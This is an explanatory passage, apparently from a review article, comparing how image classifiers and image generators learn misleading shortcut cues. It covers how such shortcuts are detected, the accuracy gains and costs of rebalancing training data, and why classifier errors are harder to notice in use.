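| How researchers detect the shortcut | Accuracy by group, or pictures with and without the cue | Prompts that differ only in the cue, with a judge to score the pictures |
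| Is the right knowledge present but unused? | Often; a new last layer can bring it out | Probably, for many layouts; fine-tuning on mirrored pictures seems to bring it out |
| What rebalancing achieves | Worst-group accuracy rises from 74.9% to 92.9%; average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 94.2% | In FLUX-dev, reversed accuracy rises from 24.7% to 49.3%; aligned accuracy rises from 79.8% to 83.2% |
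| Who notices the failure | Someone who knows the correct label | Anyone who looks closely at a wrong picture; for a default, only someone who compares many |

A test for shortcuts is easy to set up but hard to score in an image generator, and the reverse is true in a classifier. Swapping two nouns in a prompt takes seconds, but a person or an automated system then has to judge the images. A classifier's answers are trivial to score, but a researcher has to suspect the cue first and then obtain images that break the correlation.

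For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then looked for misleading features, such as an umbrella that made the model report rain on a sunny day. An image generator drew each scene with and without the feature. The researchers kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. Image generators also have shortcuts, so people had to check that the pictures matched their descriptions.

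The evidence for unused knowledge is also stronger for classifiers. Last-layer retraining leaves the rest of the network untouched, so the knowledge must have been there before. Fine-tuning on mirrored pictures changes weights throughout the image network, so the model could more easily have learned something new. Image generators have no single last layer that combines the evidence. The closest equivalent was the experiment with coloured circles, in which replacing only the part that processes the prompt revealed a hidden ability.

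Rebalancing loses a classifier some accuracy on ordinary pictures because the network stops using the background, which is informative. FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image lost no accuracy on aligned prompts, presumably because knowledge of the layouts replaced the order rule.

Training on a wider variety of misleading cues seems to help a model handle new ones. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated examples of many different misleading features, its accuracy on features it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though overall performance fell by 14%. ReBind's training on a handful of actions hardly transferred to dissimilar ones, and training on a much broader set might transfer better.

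Researchers can also rebalance a training set without knowing the misleading cue. *SAGE* (2026) relies on the tendency of pictures with the same misleading feature to cluster in a pretrained vision network, and adds generated pictures to even out the training set. It reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels. For image generators, the equivalent would be to find clusters of captions that share an unsuspected cue, which nobody appears to have done.

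Classifier failures are easier to miss in use than those of image generators. A network that is right 97.3% of the time looks reliable, and its one-word answer does not show what it relied on. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that appeared to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. A doctor who saw only the diagnosis could not have known this. If an image generator draws a clock with the 3 on the left, anyone who looks at the picture can see the error, though nobody may look if the picture goes straight into an automated process.
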